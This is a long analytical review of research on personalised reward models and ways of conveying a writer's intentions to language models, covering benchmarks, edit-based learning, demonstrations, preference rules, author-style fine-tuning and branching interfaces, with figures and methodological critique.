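Ordinary datasets may contain few pairs on which personal taste decides the outcome. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) has 2,830 pairs designed so that it does. The questions came from real people and cover the arts, lifestyle and society. Each has a rubric of about five points that a good answer for that person should address. The language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that addressed these points and another that avoided them by design, and the first counts as preferred.

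When the judges saw the question and the answers but had no information about who had asked, the highest accuracy was 75.94%, for Gemini 3 Flash on the lifestyle questions. It scored 72.4% on the arts and 75.5% on society. These scores show how accurate a judge can be using only general ideas of quality. When the researchers gave Gemini the correct rubric, it scored between 97.8% and 99.1%, so knowledge of the person could have improved its accuracy considerably.

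Ma and colleagues attribute the scores of around 75% to an overlap between personal needs and common sense, since many people want a clearly organised answer that gives them something to do. But the preferred answers were also better in ways that had little to do with one person. Annotators rated them between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.30 to 4.55 for the rejected ones. This gap is to be expected, because the writer of the rejected answers was told to leave out what the person needed. Simple classifiers that used only style features, such as sentence length or the frequency of common words, also identified the preferred answer 61–65% of the time. However, rewording all the answers barely changed the accuracy of six reward models, so those models were probably not relying on surface wording.

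### Raw histories and inferred rubrics

A deployed system would not have the correct rubric, but it might have the person's history. Ma and colleagues found that giving the judges up to ten earlier questions from the same person, along with her written explanations, lowered accuracy.

This is probably because a reward model learns to score answers to the current prompt. Suppose the author asks how a story about estranged siblings might end, and her history includes questions about train timetables, funerals and a cover letter. A reward model could treat all of this as part of the request and give a good answer a low score for ignoring the timetables. To use the history properly, it would have to work out what the old questions imply about the new one, which it wasn't trained to do.

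Ma and colleagues therefore trained a separate language model, called a planner, on other questions whose rubrics were known. The planner reads the person's history and her new question and writes a likely rubric. For the author, it might write "discuss endings without a reconciliation". The judge then checks the answers against this list, which is much more like the instructions it was trained on. Accuracy recovered and often rose above the judges' accuracy with no history, but it stayed far below their accuracy with the correct rubric.

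The researchers also trained versions of VPL, PAL and SynthesizeMe and gave some of them a summary of each person. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the summary helped in 12 of 15 cases. But an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with 3 billion parameters and no summary scored best in every subject, at 69–71%, though the paper's appendix suggests that it too received some context about the user. The benchmark has only one question per person, so VPL and PAL could not learn from each person's earlier choices as they normally would, and the results are a poor guide to how well those two methods work as designed.

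### Does accuracy predict better texts?

An author cares more about the texts a reward model helps to produce than about its accuracy on pairs. Ma and colleagues used six scalar reward models to steer a small language model, then had a larger language model grade the texts against each person's rubric. They compared how the six reward models ranked by accuracy with how they ranked by these grades.

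The rank correlation was 0.26 when the system kept the best of 16 drafts and 0.37 after reinforcement learning, on a scale where identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones average 0. Two older benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. But with only six models, a random ranking would reach 0.26 about a third of the time and 0.37 about a quarter of the time, so these correlations are weak evidence that the benchmark predicts anything.

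The same reward model came first in all the rankings. But the least accurate of the six, which scored between 48.5% and 59.0%, led to the second-best texts under both methods. Reinforcement learning with two of the six reward models made the average text worse than the unsteered model's. Overoptimisation may explain this, because the researchers had set the KL penalty to zero.

### Who should judge a personalised answer?

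In both *Personalized RewardBench* and *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026), the people who asked the questions never said which answer they preferred. Zhang, Liu and August took conversations from a public collection of chatbot logs and used a language model to extract lasting facts about each user, such as a liking for bullet points. Three hired annotators decided which of these facts mattered for a new prompt. Five language models then wrote one answer using the relevant facts and one generic answer, and the annotators compared the two on a five-point scale.

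The annotators rated 54.6% of the personalised answers equal to or worse than the generic ones. The best language models averaged only slightly above the midpoint of the scale. Language models acting as judges gave personalised answers higher marks than the annotators did. Several scored an answer higher when it mentioned a fact about the user, for instance by opening with her interest in machine learning, which hardly affected the annotators' ratings.

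Zhang, Liu and August also trained reward models to predict the annotators' ratings. The predictions correlated with the ratings at about 0.3, close to the 0.325 correlation between one annotator and another. If the models were predicting the average of the three annotators, as the paper suggests, this comparison overstates how well they did relative to people. An average is easier to predict than one person's rating because chance differences partly cancel. If any two annotators correlate at 0.325, a model that had learned everything they have in common could reach a correlation of about 0.77 with the average of three.

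None of these figures measures what the users would have thought. An annotator who reads that a user likes bullet points can check whether an answer has them, but can't tell whether this user would want them in a letter of condolence. The user might also value a small change that the annotators found pointless. The 54.6% could be too high or too low. Zhang, Liu and August write that the person being served should ideally be the judge.

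Researchers have a practical reason for using substitutes, since, as Bose and colleagues point out, they can't ask the people in a recorded dataset about newly written text. Some of the tests above come much closer than others to asking the right person.

| Test | Whose preference it concerns | Who or what decided which answer was better |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | The person who wrote the prompt | The same person |
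| Community Alignment | The rater | The same rater, often for a prompt shared with others |
| PersonalLLM | A simulated user | A combination of reward models |
| Ma and colleagues | The person who asked the question | A rubric of that person's needs |
| Zhang, Liu and August | A chatbot user | Three hired annotators |

Of the datasets, PRISM comes closest to an author judging drafts she has asked for. Eldagla and colleagues found no benefit from personal weights on two datasets, one of which was PRISM, so the weak results can't all be due to using raters who hadn't asked for the text they judged.

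### Why is the gain so small?

A shortage of ratings probably helps explain the PRISM result. It explains the Community Alignment result less well, because people there with more than 200 pairs gained nothing from personalisation. If that many comparisons are too few, the method is of little use to a writer. At the earlier estimate of 12 minutes to compare two 1,500-word drafts, 225 comparisons would take her 45 hours.

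People's tastes may also change from one prompt to the next, as the author's did between the wedding speech and the sisters' story. A model with fixed weights for each person would average out these changes. None of these studies reports showing people the same pair twice, which would at least separate firm preferences from careless choices.

The numbers that represent the texts could also be a cause. Eldagla and colleagues took theirs from a reward model trained on pooled ratings, and such training does little to make a model retain qualities on which people's preferences cancel out. Lee and colleagues retrained the whole underlying model and found a small gain. But they also retrained it for VPL and LoRe, and neither did better than the pooled model on PRISM.

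A larger model doesn't seem to help either. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports that ordinary pooled models were 63.3% accurate on a version of PRISM with 8 billion parameters and 63.4% with 70 billion. On pairs from a chatbot comparison site, the larger model was almost 4 points more accurate than the smaller one. The pooled models' errors on PRISM therefore probably come from something like personal taste or chance, which a better reading of the text wouldn't fix.

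The remaining possibility is that people differ little in what they want from everyday chat answers. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 people from Community Alignment into two halves and trained a separate model on each. The first half's model correctly predicted 67.0% of the second half's choices, and the second half's own model predicted 67.2%. So the two halves agree on average, though individuals within each half could still differ.

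A mixture of these explanations fits the evidence best. Strong tastes that stay the same across topics seem to be rare in chat data, because Eldagla and colleagues' method would probably have found them if they were common. It could easily have missed weaker tastes and tastes that depend on the topic. An average could also hide a few unusual people, who might include an author with an unpopular aim. If personal weights raised accuracy by 10 points for 2% of raters, average accuracy would rise by only 0.2 points, too little to notice in these tests.

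### From chat answers to fiction

Personal taste might matter more in fiction than in answers to factual questions. People who ask a factual question mostly want a correct and readable answer, but two good writers can want opposite endings for the same story. If taste does matter more in fiction, a pooled model would mispredict more of an author's choices there, and a personalised model could improve on it more.

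But fiction could also make the personal part harder to learn, because an author's choices in one story may be a poor guide to her choices in the next. Story drafts take much longer to compare than PRISM's short answers, so she will rate fewer of them.

Systems that build a profile from past conversations can also record fiction as facts about the user. Zhang, Liu and August analysed the extracted facts that annotators doubted, and found that in 16% of these cases the language model had treated the content of a task as information about the user. In one example, it inferred from a made-up cover letter that the user had five years of marketing experience. A system reading drafts of the sisters' story could similarly infer that the author is estranged from her own sister, or that she likes sad endings in general.

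One test does use the work of real writers. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter generative reward model reached accuracies of 93.8% on CCAT and 94.6% on CMCC, two collections of texts by known authors. These are far higher than anything on PRISM and suggest a reward model can learn to recognise how a person writes from very few examples. But recognising an author's style is a different task from predicting which draft she would choose. A warm reunion written in her style might score well on such a test, though she would still reject it.

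An author could test a personalised model on her own choices, but one person rarely makes enough of them for a clear result. Suppose she sets aside 100 comparisons, and the personalised and pooled models disagree on 20 of them. If the personalised model is right about 12 of those 20, its accuracy is 4 percentage points higher than the pooled model's, more than twice the gain that Lee and colleagues found on PRISM. But random guessing would get at least 12 of the 20 right about a quarter of the time. Researchers could get a firmer answer by combining such tests from many authors, as long as each author judged drafts of her own work.

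## Can edits, examples and written instructions convey an intention better than ratings?

An author who dislikes a draft can rewrite the sentence that bothers her, give the system a few pages of her own to imitate, or tell it what to change. Each takes more work than rating the draft, but it can also introduce something that none of the drafts contained. If every draft ends in a reunion, the author can't show by choosing among them that she wants the sisters to miss each other at the station, but she can change a sentence so that they do.

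### Learning from corrections

*Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) aims to reduce how much users have to edit a writing assistant's text. In each round of its framework, PRELUDE, a user supplies a document or some notes, the assistant writes a text, and the user corrects it. PRELUDE measures the correction by edit distance, the smallest number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the assistant's version into the user's. The assistant tries to keep the total low by working out, in words, what the user wants.

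Their algorithm, CIPHER, does this without retraining the language model. After a round with substantial edits, it prompts the model to infer a preference that would explain them, and stores that preference with a numerical representation of the document. When a new document arrives, CIPHER finds the one or five most similar earlier documents, depending on the version, merges their stored preferences into a single description and adds it to the prompt. The user can read and correct this description.

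Looking up similar documents lets CIPHER handle an author who wants warmth in a wedding speech but not in a tragedy. In the tests, for example, the user wanted playful storytelling for news articles and bullet points for encyclopedia pages. Over 200 summaries, CIPHER needed 32,974 token edits, 32% fewer than the 48,269 needed by an assistant that learned nothing. Two assistants that kept a single description for every kind of document did worse than the one that learned nothing, needing about 58,000 and 65,000 edits. On emails, CIPHER cut the edits by 73%, from 31,103 to 8,391. An assistant that knew the true preferences needed only 6,573 edits on summaries and 1,851 on emails. CIPHER closed 37% of the gap between the assistant that learned nothing and this one on summaries, and 78% on emails.

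GPT-4 played the user in these tests. It checked every text against a fixed preference that the researchers had set for that kind of document, and edited only the texts that fell short. An author can change their mind or edit for other reasons.

People took part only in small checks. Seven of them compared 15 pairs of summaries for quality, and the majority preferred CIPHER's summary to the strongest rival's in 11 pairs, a result that random choices would equal or beat about 6% of the time. Three others edited summaries to fit a preference that the researchers gave them rather than their own.

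Edit distance also measures how much the author types, which may have little to do with how much an edit matters. Suppose a draft ends, "Anna stepped onto the platform and saw her," and the author changes "her" to "no one". This edit of about two tokens removes the reunion, while changing the punctuation throughout might take fifty tokens. When the edit distance is within a tolerance that the developer sets, CIPHER treats its current description as correct and doesn't request an explanation. With a tolerance of two tokens, it would treat the removal of the reunion as approval. If the author throws the draft away and starts again, she leaves no edit to learn from.

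### A few pages of her own

*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents DITTO, a method that uses texts a person has written, or has corrected until she is satisfied. It needs fewer than ten of these demonstrations and builds preference pairs from them without asking anyone to compare texts.

DITTO first trains a language model briefly on the demonstrations. The model then writes its own texts for the same prompts, and DITTO ranks each demonstration above the model's texts for that prompt. DITTO then trains the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. The model writes new texts, and the cycle repeats. In 70% of the training pairs, a demonstration ranks above a text from the current model, and in 20% it ranks above one from an earlier version. In the other 10%, a text from a later version ranks above one from an earlier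 version. With four demonstrations, ten texts for each and four rounds, DITTO would have 160 pairs in which a demonstration ranks above a text written by the model.

Those 160 pairs contain no more information about the author's wishes than her four texts do, because DITTO simply assumes she would prefer her own text every time. This assumption is reasonable while the drafts sound like a chatbot, but if the model writes a better last line than hers, DITTO still trains it to avoid that line.

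GPT-4 judged most of the tests. In each comparison, it read two texts imitating one of 20 authors and picked the one closer to a real text by that author. DITTO, given seven demonstrations from each author, won 77% of its comparisons with other methods.

In a separate study of DITTO, Shaikh and colleagues had the people who provided the demonstrations judge the results. They recruited 16 participants on Twitter, many of them doctoral students. Each participant named four emails they might need to write and provided two demonstrations each for two of them, often by editing a GPT-4 draft. The participants then compared emails written by five methods for the other two tasks, without knowing which method had written each email.

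| Method | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| DITTO, using the small model Mistral 7B | 68.8% |
| Mistral 7B with ordinary training on the demonstrations | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the demonstrations in its prompt | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with a prompt that the participant wrote and revised | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with only the task | 27.3% |

The participants' own instructions raised GPT-4's share by about 20 points. Demonstrations in the prompt did about 5 points better than instructions, but each figure comes from only 128 comparisons, so that difference could easily be due to chance. DITTO's lead is better supported, though some of it may come from avoiding GPT-4's stock phrases, such as "hope this message finds you well". The study gives good evidence for training on demonstrations, but doesn't settle whether examples in a prompt convey more than instructions do.

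Shaikh and colleagues also compared demonstrations with ratings. One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of the model's drafts. Training on the 500 judgements worked less well than DITTO did with the four demonstrations. Ratings helped more when the drafts came from a model already trained on the demonstrations, but 500 were still not enough to match DITTO. Choosing between the model's ordinary drafts probably made little difference because they were all so far from what the researcher wanted. The result comes from a single person, who had helped to design the method.

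Demonstrations also take much less time to write for emails than for stories. Someone can write four emails in half an hour, but an author might need weeks to write four last scenes. Those scenes would show the model how she handles dialogue but not how this story should end, unless one of them were the ending itself, in which case she would no longer need the model to write it. Demonstrations therefore work best for aims that recur. An author with several finished chapters can use them to show her voice without writing anything new, but she still has to convey what happens next.

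### Preferences written as rules

A preference agent is a small language model that writes instructions for a larger one. In *Unsupervised Human Preference Learning*, Shashidhar, Chinta and colleagues (2024) train one on a person's past writing. The large model first writes a text from a brief, with no information about the person. It then compares its text with what the person wrote and lists rules that would close the gap, such as using shorter sentences or leaving out the greeting. The small model learns to produce these rules from the brief alone. For a new brief, the small model writes the rules and the large model follows them.

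The researchers tested this on emails from the energy company Enron, product reviews from Amazon, and articles from *The New Yorker*. GPT-4o chose the texts written with rules over the large model's unguided texts 74.1% of the time, and over texts written with a few examples in the prompt 62.0% of the time. Human raters chose them more often, 84.5% and 73.4% of the time, respectively.

But all these judges were asked which text was closer to the real one, and none of them was the person whose writing the system imitated. The *New Yorker* articles have 401 authors, so the agent learned a house style rather than one person's. The Enron emails give better evidence of personal style. Agents each trained on one of five senders generally did best at imitating their own sender.

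The briefs are a more serious problem for studying intentions. A language model wrote them by condensing each finished text into bullet points, so each brief already contained the person's main decisions. A brief for the sisters' story would include their failure to meet, and the agent would decide only how to tell the story.

Rules written by people performed 16.8% worse than rules written by models. Shashidhar and colleagues suggest that a model may understand words like "concise" or "informal" differently from a person. They also found that Llama models followed rules from other Llama models better than rules from GPT-4. The human rule-writers were expert annotators describing someone else's style, so an author describing her own might do better or worse.

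This result concerns style, which is hard to put into words. Events are much easier to describe. "The sisters must not meet" is a short instruction that a model is unlikely to misunderstand, and no agent could have learned it from the author's emails. She should write the rule for the ending herself, but she might do better to let a model draft the rules for her prose style from her earlier chapters and then correct the draft.

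### A model trained on one author's books

A published author can supply far more than ten examples. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) tested what a model can learn from everything an author has published. They asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes, to imitate 50 celebrated authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. Three language models, including GPT-4o, received the same instructions as the writers: 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style, and a detailed description of the excerpt's content.

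The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe the content of each passage, and trained each copy to write the passages from their descriptions. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and machine excerpts without knowing which was which. The table gives the share of comparisons in which they chose the machine's excerpt.

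| | Expert writers: closer to the author's style | Expert writers: better written | General readers: closer to the author's style | General readers: better written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with instructions and samples | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| Model fine-tuned on the author's books | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

(The first row is calculated from the odds ratios in the paper. These can look alarming: a ratio of 16.65 sounds like a 17-to-1 preference for the machine, but the paper divides the odds of choosing the machine by the odds of choosing the human, so it corresponds to about 4 to 1.)

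Fine-tuning changed the experts' clear preference for human writing into a moderate preference for the machine's. A detector of machine-written text caught 97% of the excerpts from prompted models but only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones. How much an author had published made little difference. General readers as a group preferred the fine-tuned excerpts, but they hardly agreed about which excerpt in a pair was better written, so their 70% preference is a poor guide to what any one reader would choose.

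In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analyse the reasons given by judges in the same contest, including 131 lay readers. Lay readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while the experts wrote about narrative voice and characters' inner lives. Chakrabarty and Dhillon also interviewed 21 of the writers after telling them that they had preferred machine-written excerpts. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good machine writing from human writing, and writers began to see process and intention, rather than quality, as the point of writing.

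The main weakness for an author is that none of the 50 imitated authors judged the results. The human competitors were also imitators, so the models outperformed other imitators, not the authors themselves. Readers compared only one excerpt from each fine-tuned model with three human ones, so the result for any single author depends on one short machine-written text.

### Does a matching style serve a new aim?

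In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, the description of what each excerpt should contain came from a passage the author had already written, so the model did not have to decide what would happen, in what order or from whose point of view. The experiment shows that a model can carry out such decisions in an author's style, but it does not show that the model can make the next decisions as she would.

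The novelist Vauhini Vara had a similar test done with passages from her own then-unpublished novel. In Literary Hub's *When AI Tries to Sound Like Us*, an edited conversation, she describes how a model trained on her earlier books wrote its own versions of the passages from descriptions. Her friend Karan Mahajan, a novelist who had read her work for some 20 years, could not reliably pick out hers. This is stronger evidence than imitation of published work, because the new novel was not in the training data. Vara found the result painful because she takes pride in doing something new with each book. But she had chosen some passages that she thought might pass for machine writing, and the model still needed descriptions of what the passages were about.

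Vara also doubts that style can be separated from the rest of a story. In her view, the choice of language depends on whose consciousness the narrative follows and whom it addresses. Whitney Terrell, one of the hosts, says he wrote his first novel under the influence of Cormac McCarthy's sentences, then found that he couldn't tell his second story that way and wrote much more simply. A model trained on the first book would have given him the wrong style for the second.

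The same could happen with a plot. If an author's earlier stories nearly all end in reconciliation, a model that learns them well becomes more likely to reunite the sisters. She can correct this by stating the ending she wants in her instructions, but smaller habits, such as a consoling last paragraph, may come back without her asking for them.

Mahajan sees more use for a model trained on a writer's own books. He suggests that she might let it help with sections she doesn't particularly care for, and that readers might not mind. This seems reasonable for passages where she wants what she usually wants. But Vara says the experience will push her to revise the novel to sound less like a machine. Part of her intention is now to depart from what such a model would write, and training it on more of her past work would not help with that.

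### Requests as targets

Even a clear request can lead to more changes than the author wanted. She might ask for one sentimental sentence to be cut and get back a scene with new dialogue. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel et al., 2025) measures these unwanted changes by treating a rewrite request as a target point in a space whose coordinates are reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary, and length. Each coordinate is calculated by a formula and scaled from 0 to 1.

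Suppose the elder sister's monologue measures 0.4 for both reading difficulty and formality. The author wants longer, more tangled sentences without making her sound more formal, so the target is 0.8 for difficulty and 0.4 for formality. The table shows two possible rewrites.

| | Reading difficulty | Formality | Distance from target | Shortfall in the requested direction | Unwanted movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
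| Rewrite A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 25% | 71% |
| Rewrite B | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 80% | 0% |

The distance from the target is measured in a straight line, which for rewrite A gives √(0.1² + 0.3²), or 0.32. The shortfall is the missing 0.1 of difficulty as a share of the 0.4 the author asked for. The unwanted movement is the 0.3 change in formality as a share of the total distance the text moved, 0.42.

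A single score based on distance would be the same for both rewrites, although the author would want to correct them differently. She can see from the separate measurements that rewrite A needs to be less formal and rewrite B needs to be much more difficult.

Chang and colleagues tested language models on 2,048 requests, each pairing one of 64 source texts with a random target. The requests included unusual combinations, such as harder to read but less formal, as often as common ones. The largest Llama model had a median distance from the target of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for random guessing. Its median unwanted movement was 0.718, so most of its rewrites also made large changes that the request hadn't called for. Larger models were better at making the requested change but hardly better at leaving everything else alone. The largest Llama model also did worse when a request went against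 the usual association between difficult and formal prose (0.535 against 0.404), which is a problem for an author whose effect depends on an unusual combination.

More detailed prompts did not solve the problem, but generating several drafts and keeping the one nearest the target helped. With four drafts, a small Llama model had a median distance of 0.404 from the target, lower than GPT-4.1 with one draft. But each further doubling of the number of drafts lowered the distance by at most 0.031.

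The researchers then trained the small model by reinforcement learning, using only difficulty and formality as coordinates and penalizing distance from the target. The average distance fell from 0.300 to 0.119, whereas choosing from 128 drafts by the untrained model gave 0.210. Unwanted movement did not improve (0.147 before and 0.160 after), partly because the untrained model had copied the source text unchanged in 13% of cases, which causes no side effects. A single number can therefore train a model well if it measures distance from the author's own target, but she can't learn from it what went wrong with a particular draft.

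No person judged any of these rewrites, and the targets were not anyone's real wishes. The models are also older, and current ones may have fewer side effects. Formulas for reading difficulty and formality can't measure whether a reader expects the sisters to meet. The benchmark still points to an advantage of editing by hand, because an author who deletes an embrace herself can be sure that the dialogue around it hasn't changed.

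### Choosing branches by hand

Loom, an interface for writing with language models, displays a text as a tree. At any point, the model offers several continuations, and the writer alone chooses which to follow. She can later return to a branch she passed over.

Suppose an author writes a 1,500-word story this way, choosing among four continuations every 100 words. She reads 6,000 words in all, which takes 24 minutes at 250 words a minute. Reading four complete drafts would take just as long, but choosing one of them would convey at most 2 bits. Her 15 choices convey up to 30 bits and select one of more than a billion possible paths through the tree.

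Choosing a continuation at each turn saves the most time when the story an author wants is unlikely. Suppose her ending depends on three successive plot turns, and the model has a 20% chance of writing each. Only 0.8% of complete drafts would contain all three, so she would have to read 125 drafts on average, which would take 12.5 hours. If she chooses at each turn, she needs an average of five continuations to get the right one, or 15 passages in all. At 100 words each, they take six minutes to read.

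This assumes that she recognises the right branch when she sees it. Like a system that steers by scores, she has to predict where a branch will lead, but she knows where she wants it to go. If she doesn't know yet, trying several branches may help her find out. No reward model scores the branches, so the process doesn't penalise an ending for being unpopular.

Choosing among continuations takes the writer's attention. She has to stop and decide 15 times, and whenever a promising branch fails she has to go back and read more. Shorter passages give her finer control but interrupt her more often. With a choice every 20 words, she would make 75 decisions in the same story. Choosing also helps less when the continuations are similar, and preference training tends to make them more similar. She may do better with a base model, or by typing the next sentence herself and letting the model continue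 from there.

### Where a pooled score still helps

Base models also produce more garbled and incoherent text, which is no use to an author. A pooled score can help here because almost all raters dislike such text, and the author usually does too.

How the system uses the score matters a great deal. Suppose it generates 16 last scenes for the sisters' story. Four are garbled and score −3, five withhold the reunion and score 0, six have the warm reunion and score 1, and one has the twist and scores 2. If the system shows the author only the four highest-scoring scenes, she sees the twist and three warm reunions. If it instead removes every scene that scores more than 2 points below the median of 0, it removes only the garbled ones. She still sees all five scenes that withhold the reunion, which is the ending she wants, and skipping the four garbled scenes, at 1,500 words each, saves her 24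 minutes of reading.

The cut-off has to be relative to the other drafts for the same prompt, since a score means nothing by itself. It should also be well below the middle of those drafts' scores, because small differences in score are weak evidence of what an individual wants, as the tests of the Writing Quality Reward Models showed.

A filter like this can still throw out something the author wanted. If the younger sister is feverish and her thoughts break off mid-sentence, a reward model may score her monologue as a failed draft. The system should therefore keep rejected drafts for the author to review, especially when she has asked for something strange.
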